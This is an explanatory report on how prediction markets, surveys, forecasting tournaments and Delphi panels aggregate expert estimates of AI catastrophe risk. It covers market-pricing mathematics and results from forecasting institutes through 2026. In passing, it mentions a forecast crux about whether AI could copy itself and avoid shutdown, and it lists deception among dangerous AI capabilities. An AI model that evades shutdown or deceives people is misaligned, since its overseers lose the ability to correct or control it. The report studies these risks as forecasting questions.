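# Aggregating expert forecasts of AI risk through prediction markets and agent-based simulation

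## What does it mean for a market to aggregate expert forecasts?

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) give very different probabilities that the technology will cause a disaster. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention would like a single number. In 2003, the economist Robin Hanson described the general problem that people who estimate the same quantity often give different answers, while the person asking wants one estimate that combines what they all know.

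A prediction market is one proposed way to aggregate expert forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People commonly read the price as a probability, so 3 cents means 3%. The University of Iowa ran a related market on candidates' vote shares in the 1988 US presidential election, and commercial exchanges now list contracts on inflation, disease outbreaks and the climate. Researchers also simulate prediction markets with artificial traders to learn how the price depends on who trades and under what rules.

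### The $1 contract

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain kind of AI disaster happens by a certain date, and it sells for 3 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 5% values the contract at 5 cents, its average payout at those odds, so she buys. A thousand contracts cost her $30, and she expects them to pay $50. A trader with belief *b* who buys at price *p* expects to gain *b* − *p* on each contract. Someone who thinks the chance is only 1% sells, because he collects 3 cents for a contract on which he expects to pay out 1 cent. The exchange itself takes no side, since every contract must have both a buyer and a seller, as Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) point out in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*.

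Net buying pushes the price up and net selling pushes it down. The first trader stops buying at 5 cents, because another contract would then cost exactly what she thinks it is worth. If the price settles, it does so when nobody with money left expects to gain from trading further.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe how one contract's price responded to news. In the summer of 2003, the betting exchange Tradesports offered a contract that paid $100 if John Poindexter lost his job at DARPA, the US military's research agency, by the end of August. It first traded at about $40. Around lunchtime on July 31, the first reports of an impending resignation appeared, and within minutes the price was near $80, hours before most people had heard the news. The price fell back towards $50 as August passed and Poindexter stayed. On August 12 he wrote that he would leave on the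 29th, and the contract closed at $96.

Anyone who reads a price as a probability assumes that traders care only about their average winnings. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find this reasonable for small stakes, except when the event itself would change how much a dollar matters to traders. An AI catastrophe would be such an event.

### Two ways to trade

Most prediction markets in 2004 used a continuous double auction, which matches offers to buy and sell as they arrive and keeps the unmatched ones in a list called an order book. *How to Determine the Probability of the Higgs Boson Detection* (2009) describes a purchase on the exchange Intrade, where a contract paid 100 points if physicists found the particle by the end of 2011. A buyer could pay 44 points, the lowest price any seller would then accept, and get the contract at once, or offer 43 points and risk finding no seller.

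In an order book, every trade needs someone willing to take the other side. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, considers a case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. The others have good reason not to trade, since anyone eager to trade with them is probably better informed. No trade takes place, so the one person's knowledge never reaches the price. This matters for specialised questions about AI, where few people may know much and the rest may know that they don't.

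Hanson's remedy was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula after each trade, so an expert can trade even when no one else is trading. Each trader in effect replaces the previous forecast with a new one and, when the outcome is known, gains or loses according to how much better or worse the new forecast scores. A patron subsidizes the market in return for the information. Hanson's best-known formula for adjusting the price is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

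### Surveys, tournaments and Delphi panels

A survey is the simplest alternative. Each respondent states a probability, and the researcher pools the answers, combining them with a formula such as a mean or median. Since nobody has money at stake, the answers carry no risk premium, the distortion in a price that arises when traders want extra pay for bearing risk or will pay extra to avoid it. Diercks and colleagues count this as an advantage of surveys, but they also note that surveys update slowly and that some respondents stick to earlier answers or worry about their reputations. In forecasts of interest rates made 150 days before a decision by the US central bank, the average error of prices on Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, was very similar to that of the professional forecasters whom the New York Fed surveys. However, Kalshi prices change throughout the day rather than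 every six weeks, as the survey results do.

The wording of a question can also affect survey results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap is to be expected because the second question also covers economic deployment, but that may not explain all 69 years.

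In a forecasting tournament, people submit probabilities, revise them as news comes in, and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The organiser can see who has been accurate and give those forecasters more weight. A market weights people by the money they stake. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that weighting by money may be no improvement when each forecaster's accuracy is visible. Some tournaments add discussion, which doesn't always produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters (generalists selected for their accurate records on short-term questions) and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

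A Delphi panel controls discussion more tightly. A moderator collects estimates and reasons from the panelists, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and invites them to revise. After a few rounds, the moderator reports the final spread or a pooled figure. Anonymity makes it easier for panelists to contradict a senior colleague or change their minds without losing face. Traders in a market also see a running summary of what others think, in the form of the price, but they don't see the reasons behind it.

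Hanson argues for trading over pooling because a stated probability doesn't show the evidence behind it. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, investigate, and arrive at 10%. If they read the same study, their joint evidence still supports 10%. If they found separate evidence that is independent given the true answer, each one's evidence supports odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these gives odds of 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1.2%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 10% in both cases. Traders can do better in principle, because they watch each other act and can consider why someone is still selling at 10 cents.

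A market pools the views of the people who trade in it, so it includes experts' views only if the experts trade or other traders read their views. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, from June 2026, compares some market prices with scientists' estimates. The exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record at 34% and 32%, close to climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's estimate of 28%. Polymarket's price for the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic within the year was 19% after an outbreak on a cruise ship in early May and 5% by the time of the article. An infectious disease specialist called the chance "very, very low". The climate traders had good public data, but the epidemiologist Bill Hanage suggested that the hantavirus price may have had more to do with anxiety left over from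 COVID-19.

### Why simulate a market?

In a real market, people can observe the price but not the beliefs behind it, and even a purchase is weak evidence of what the buyer believes. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a trader who would lose money if Bitcoin fell and who buys a contract that pays out if it does. She is buying insurance, and may well think a fall is unlikely.

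Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that even if everyone trades on belief alone, the price may only partly identify traders' beliefs when those beliefs differ. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* responded that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the traders' mean belief, though this depends on how the beliefs are spread and how strongly traders dislike risk. Both are hard to observe on a live exchange.

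In a simulated market, the researcher sets the traders' beliefs. She might give twenty artificial traders the belief 2% and another twenty the belief 10%, give each of them $100, and let them trade. The mean belief is 6%, so if the price settles at 6 cents, it matches the mean. If it settles at 3 cents, she can run the market again with more cautious traders, or with the money distributed differently, to find out what lowered the price. No real exchange allows this, because each market runs only once and researchers can't observe the traders' beliefs.

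These artificial traders may be rule-based, with beliefs and orders that follow fixed equations. More recently, researchers have used language-model traders, for which a large language model generates the decisions. The researcher has less control over these traders because she chooses only what information each one receives.

Laboratory markets with human participants fall between simulations and real exchanges. The experimenter hands out the information and so can know what Wolfers and Zitzewitz call the "true price", but participants decide for themselves how to interpret that information. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that Plott and Sunder saw bubble-like behaviour in very simple markets of this kind. A simulation gives more control than a laboratory, but its traders only follow rules someone wrote or act on a language model's output, and people on a real exchange may behave differently.

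### Three claims that can come apart

"The market converged on 3%" can mean that the price stopped moving, or that it stopped at the probability the traders jointly believe. A listener may also take it to mean that the danger really is about 3%. People often confuse these meanings, though each can be true without the next. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022), a mathematical study of traders with differing beliefs, treats when the price converges and how to interpret the price it converges to as separate questions.

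*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and forecast whether the two coins differ. Whatever each of them sees, the chance that the other's coin differs is one half, so both announce 50% and neither has a reason to revise. If they traded a $1 contract on the event, its price could stay at 50 cents permanently, even though they would know the answer if they shared their results.

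The price has therefore settled at the wrong value, even though it exactly equals the mean of the two beliefs. "What the traders jointly believe" depends on why they disagree. If they simply hold different opinions, it can only be some kind of average. If they hold different pieces of evidence, it is the probability they would reach if they shared all of it, which may be far from the average.

A change to the story shows how the second claim differs from the third. Suppose Alice and Bob compare notes, but Bob has misread his coin in bad light. Alice reports heads and Bob reports tails, so the price goes to $1, which matches what they jointly believe. Both coins actually show heads, so the contract pays nothing.

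In 2003, Tradesports listed contracts on whether anyone would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by May, June, July or September. The four prices moved closely together, which suggests that traders were taking in the same news at about the same time. But the public information was poor, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz judge that the markets could be misled as easily as public opinion.

A simulation can test the first two claims because the researcher knows what beliefs or evidence she gave the agents. For the third, she can only compare the price with an outcome that she also specified.

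### Brier scores and calibration

Testing the third claim requires real outcomes and a way to score forecasts against them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

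Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is 5%, a report of 5% scores 0.0475 on average, and a report of 3% scores 0.0479. Because this difference is so small, researchers studying rare disasters need a great many questions to show by Brier score that one forecaster's 5% was better than another's 3%.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 5% on 200 questions and 10 of the events occur, she is calibrated at that level. If only 4 occur, the rate was 2% and her forecasts were too high. Prediction markets also tend to overestimate unlikely events. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) describes research that found Kalshi's traders overvalued long shots in politics, entertainment and economics, even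 though prices broadly tracked the odds. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give an older example from July 2003, when the S&P 500 stock index stood at 985. Traders on Tradesports were offering to buy at $5 and sell at $8 a contract that paid $100 if the index ended the year below 600. Prices in the much larger options market implied that the contract was worth about $1.

Checking calibration requires a set of questions whose outcomes are known. Weather and elections provide many such questions. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of advanced AI lack such a set, and that experts in the field have no track record on this kind of question, however much they know about the systems.

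## Do experts on AI risk share an estimate?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute opened in June 2022, did not produce good shared predictions about AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explains that the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular threats to humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to make good shared predictions.

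### The 2022 tournament

The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages between June and October. They made forecasts individually, then discussed them in teams and revised their numbers and written explanations. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

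The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe, defined as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the tournament.

Some participants blamed the format. One superforecaster wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions and that it had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Another participant said only about a third of his group joined in.

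Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material may also have influenced people, since it listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. When the organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another.

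Part of the disagreement was about how soon very capable AI will arrive. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with a comparably large effect, exists by 2070. That is still only a third of the experts' 3%. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

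### Eight weeks on one question

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned experts, so this group does not represent AI researchers in general.

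The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate had little to do with some of this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

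Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI is coming. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about four things:

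- how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Much of the disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics is about timing. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. Their estimates were closer over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very poor, and the concerned group giving 40%. A prediction market contract that expires in 2100 would therefore make the two groups look much further apart than one that expires in a thousand years.

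These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents they reached. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

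Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's forecasts for 2100. To illustrate the size of the effect they found, they describe a concerned participant whose forecast for 2100 starts at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, equals her starting forecast, as it should.

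One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The concerned group would worry less if 2030 passed without one, because AI would have progressed for years without the danger appearing. But the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

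Otherwise, the groups mostly wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence about near-term economic effects would not have changed either group's views much, but both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

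Alice and Bob, who each saw one coin, would have agreed as soon as they told each other what they saw. The 22 participants discussed their views for eight weeks and still disagreed, which suggests that they differed less in their evidence than in how they interpreted it. If so, a market price could only be an average of their estimates, and the choice of average makes a large difference. The ordinary mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%.

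### Which group was right about the short term?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

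| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the Olympiad figures would have Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The four errors are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to get several forecasts wrong.

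The pattern continued after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The tournament results don't show that experts are more likely than superforecasters to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

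Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk, so giving more weight to the better forecasters would probably change the long-run estimate little. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Estimates from 2026

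The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute now collects new forecasts regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. To count, a catastrophe again had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 5% is less than half the AI experts' figure in the tournament, but it comes from a different group of people, so it doesn't show that anyone has become less worried.

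These medians also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts on all its questions to disagreement between experts, and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's conditional forecasts. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Some of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is may therefore be disagreement about how fast it will advance, as it was among the superforecasters in 2022.

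For smaller disasters, however, the superforecasters' median forecast was higher than the experts'. The panel forecast whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses four language models, each of which searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The published figure is the median of the four. The models don't trade, so AIRO pools their forecasts rather than simulating a market. They may also find the human forecasts on the web, in which case their answers are not independent of the experts'.

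*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the median forecasts of four AI models on 10 September: 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so they don't agree either. Tim Harford gave the 2050 figure as under 5% in a *Financial Times* column of 23 September. With four models, the median is the mean of the middle two forecasts, so a new answer from one model can be enough to change it.

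The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. That is a real achievement, but the tournament also gives reason to be cautious about these forecasts. It found that, at least among people, accuracy on resolved questions was little help in deciding whose forecasts to believe on unresolved ones.

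*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reports a much higher figure. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts gave AI's dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and a 12% chance with pragmatic safeguards. They disagreed about which risks were most concerning. When each expert named three top concerns, only 26.8% included the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

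Open forecasting platforms attract more people, though not necessarily to questions about disaster. By June 2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus, which pools forecasts without trading, had predicted when someone would announce the first general AI system. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had only 135 forecasters in January 2025. Their median forecast was a 75% chance of a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

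The play-money exchange Manifold has listed a market on whether an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070. After an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went viral and had a roughly $1 trillion effect on the technology sector, one reader asked whether that counted. The rules didn't explicitly exclude it, although the question's creator had probably meant harm that AI causes more directly.

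| Event | Deadline | Group and year of forecast | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters 0.38%; AI experts 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters 2.13%; AI experts 12% |
| AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics 0.12%; concerned 20% |
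| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Four AI models (AIRO), 10 September 2026 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 | Delphi study, 2025 | 21.5% (a mean) |
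| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Expert panel, 2026 | Experts 62%; superforecasters 70%; public 35% |
| AI malfunction causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | Metaculus, January 2025 | 75% |

The experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.3% to 21.5%, but most of that range may come from differing definitions of catastrophe. The expert panel's definition requires about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's requires 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which the panel would count only as a smaller harm event. Saeri and colleagues warn that such differences make comparison with forecasting tournaments difficult. Their definition also includes harm that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as the collapse of democracy, so two experts who gave the same number may have imagined quite different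 events.

The Delphi figure is also a mean, while the others are medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. Adding the study's estimates for its 24 risks would not give a valid total, because a single bioweapon attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one disaster may make another more likely. Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's forecasters put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the experts' median, which was eight times the superforecasters' median.

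### Can anyone justify a number?

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policymakers should not rely on any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. One way they consider that a forecaster could convince a sceptic is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither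 shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this in part for asteroid impacts because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop, which leaves subjective judgement. A probability based on such judgement may be only a guess, even though it looks like the output of a method.

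Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models disadvantages people who would have benefited from them, and owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. A 5% forecast is not much of an explanation if the forecasters can't say how they arrived at it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he considers extremely valuable. When they republished the essay in 2026, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

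In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, argues that if people are going to keep discussing existential risk, it is useful to record how their beliefs change and which policies they expect to work. Economists have similarly surveyed professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and governments follow the results closely.

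This is a good reason to collect the forecasts, but it doesn't answer the objection that nobody has validated them. Economists can check an inflation forecast within a year or so and learn whose forecasts to trust, but nobody can do that with a forecast of extinction by 2100. The record could show that experts had moved from 3% to 6%, and perhaps why, but not whether either number was right.

AIRO also forecasts less harmful AI-related incidents, and Harford points out that people can observe these and may learn something from them about larger risks. How much they would learn is uncertain. A forecaster could be well calibrated on cyberattacks that cost $1 billion and still be badly wrong about whether an AI system could kill 800 million people, because the larger event may depend on abilities that no existing system has.

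## When does the price settle on what the traders jointly believe?

Imagine that a superforecaster and an AI expert trade a $1 contract on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each holds their group's median belief from the 2022 tournament, which is 0.38% for the superforecaster and 3% for the expert. Assume for now that the winner can collect. The price depends on how much money each has, how much each dislikes risk, and whether either learns from the other's willingness to trade. If neither learns, the price is some kind of average of their beliefs, but if they do, the right price may be far outside the range between them.

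### Traders with fixed beliefs

Suppose that neither will change their mind and that both have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their money would please them as much as losing half of it would upset them. A trader with wealth *w* and belief *q* who buys *x* contracts at price *p* ends up with *w* + *x*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and *w* − *xp* if it doesn't. A negative *x* means selling. The trader chooses *x* to maximise expected utility:

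*q* ln(*w* + *x*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *q*) ln(*w* − *xp*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the number of contracts the trader wants:

*x* = *w*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Every purchase needs a sale, so these numbers must add up to zero across all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, so the price equals the sum of *wq* divided by the sum of *w*. This is the traders' mean belief, weighted by wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives two short proofs of this result.

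If the superforecaster and the expert have $100 each, the price is 1.69%. The expert spends $1.33 to buy about 79 contracts from the superforecaster, who stands to lose about $78. If he had $900 and she had $100, the price would be 0.64%. If those amounts were reversed, it would be 2.74%.

Different attitudes to risk produce different prices, even if the traders' beliefs are unchanged and their wealth is equal. Suppose half the traders in a market believe the probability is 0.38% and half believe it is 3%, and each has $100. Suppose also that they are all risk-neutral, so they care only about their average winnings and will stake everything on a favourable bet. At 1.69 cents, each buyer can afford about 5,900 contracts, but each seller has enough money to guarantee the payout on only about 102. Demand far exceeds supply until the price reaches 3 cents, where the buyers no longer expect to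 gain.

More cautious traders push the price the other way. Economists measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for risk-neutral traders and 1 for logarithmic ones. With a coefficient of 5, the price is about 1.2%. As the coefficient rises further, the price approaches 1.07%, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the two traders' odds. This is because very cautious traders respond to the ratio between their odds and the market's. At 1.07%, the market's odds are about 2.8 times the superforecaster's, and the expert's are about 2.8 times the market's.

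### Adding an automated market maker

These calculations find the price at which supply equals demand, but they don't show that trading will reach it. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* proves that it does when traders take turns trading with an automated market maker, provided they are risk-averse, keep their beliefs fixed, and keep returning indefinitely. Once the price settles, no trader can become better off in their own estimation without another becoming worse off. This is a good outcome for the traders, but the price isn't necessarily an accurate forecast.

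When traders have exponential utility and there are two possible outcomes, the odds implied by the final price are a geometric mean of everyone's odds, with more weight for traders who are less averse to risk. Wealth has no effect on the price, because these traders take the same bets whether they are rich or poor. An LMSR market maker behaves like one more exponential-utility trader whose belief is its opening price.

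The opening price can matter a great deal when there are few traders. If the market maker opens at 50% and has the same risk aversion as the superforecaster and the expert, the price settles at about 4.7%, higher than either of them believes. With a hundred superforecasters and a hundred experts, it falls to 1.1%, close to the 1.07% that the traders' beliefs alone would give. A sponsor who opens a market on a rare disaster at 50 cents could easily mistake the effect of the opening price for the traders' opinion.

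The price may never settle if the traders are risk-neutral. Each trader moves it all the way to their own belief, so it keeps jumping between 0.38% and 3%. Under another common type of risk aversion, the order of trading affects the final price. In one example with two traders, who had $8 and $12 to bet on three possible outcomes, the price of one outcome settled at 44.5 or 48 cents, depending on who traded first. This effect disappears when many traders arrive in random order.

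### Working back from the price to the beliefs

An official has the opposite problem if she sees a price of 3 cents but doesn't know the traders' beliefs. Manski worked out how much she could infer if the market consisted of many risk-neutral traders with equal budgets. At 3 cents, a buyer gets 33 contracts for a dollar, while a seller's dollar covers the payout on about one. Supply therefore equals demand when 3% of the traders are buying and 97% are selling. In general, the price *p* equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than *p*.

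The mean belief could still be almost anything from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 3%, the mean is lowest if the sellers all think the event is impossible and the buyers put its probability at just over 3%. The mean is then 3% of 3%, or 0.09%. It is highest, at 5.9%, if the sellers put the probability at just under 3% and the buyers are certain that the event will happen.

Manski considers prices near zero very informative about the mean, because this interval, from 0.09% to 5.9%, is under 6 percentage points wide, while a price of 50 cents allows any mean from 25% to 75%. That is true in percentage points, but an official deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would probably care more about ratios, and 5.9% is about 65 times 0.09%.

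Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that Manski had chosen a "worst-case scenario", because real traders rarely bet everything they have. When they gave simulated traders some risk aversion and spread their beliefs over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared betting prices with real beliefs, using a free contest in which an average of about 1,300 people stated a probability for each American football game. The prices were close to the mean stated probability but somewhat further from 50%, as one would expect from risk-averse traders. A risk aversion coefficient of 5 fitted the data best.

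This is good evidence that Manski's extreme cases are rare in markets on football games, but it is less reassuring for rare disasters. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable near $0 and $1, especially when beliefs vary widely. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the estimate is 50%, but it is more than half of an estimate of 1.69%. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepted that traders with logarithmic utility would produce a price equal to the mean belief, weighted by budget. He concluded that the price generally depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together.

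Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called this question "something of a red herring", because a price can predict well without matching the traders' mean belief. That is fair for elections, where people can compare prices with results. Nobody can do that for extinction by 2100, so it matters more whose beliefs the price reflects.

### Learning from each other

So far, neither trader has wondered why the other disagrees. Suppose both started at 0.1% and then found separate evidence that is independent given the true answer. His evidence multiplied the odds by 3.8, which took him to 0.38%. Hers multiplied them by 30.9, which took her to 3%. If they shared their evidence, they would apply both multipliers to the starting odds and arrive at about 10.5%.

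This is higher than either trader's own belief because each found bad news, and the two pieces together raise the probability more than either does alone. If the traders ignore what they could learn from each other, neither has any reason to pay more than 3 cents, and they will trade at 1.69 cents, about a sixth of the price their combined evidence supports.

The price won't settle on what traders jointly believe if they merely defer to it. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider traders who move part of the way from their own belief towards the price. The price is then still a weighted mean of the original beliefs, with more weight for traders who defer less, so it stays between 0.38% and 3%. To get to 10.5%, the expert has to work out what evidence led the superforecaster to 0.38% and add it to her own.

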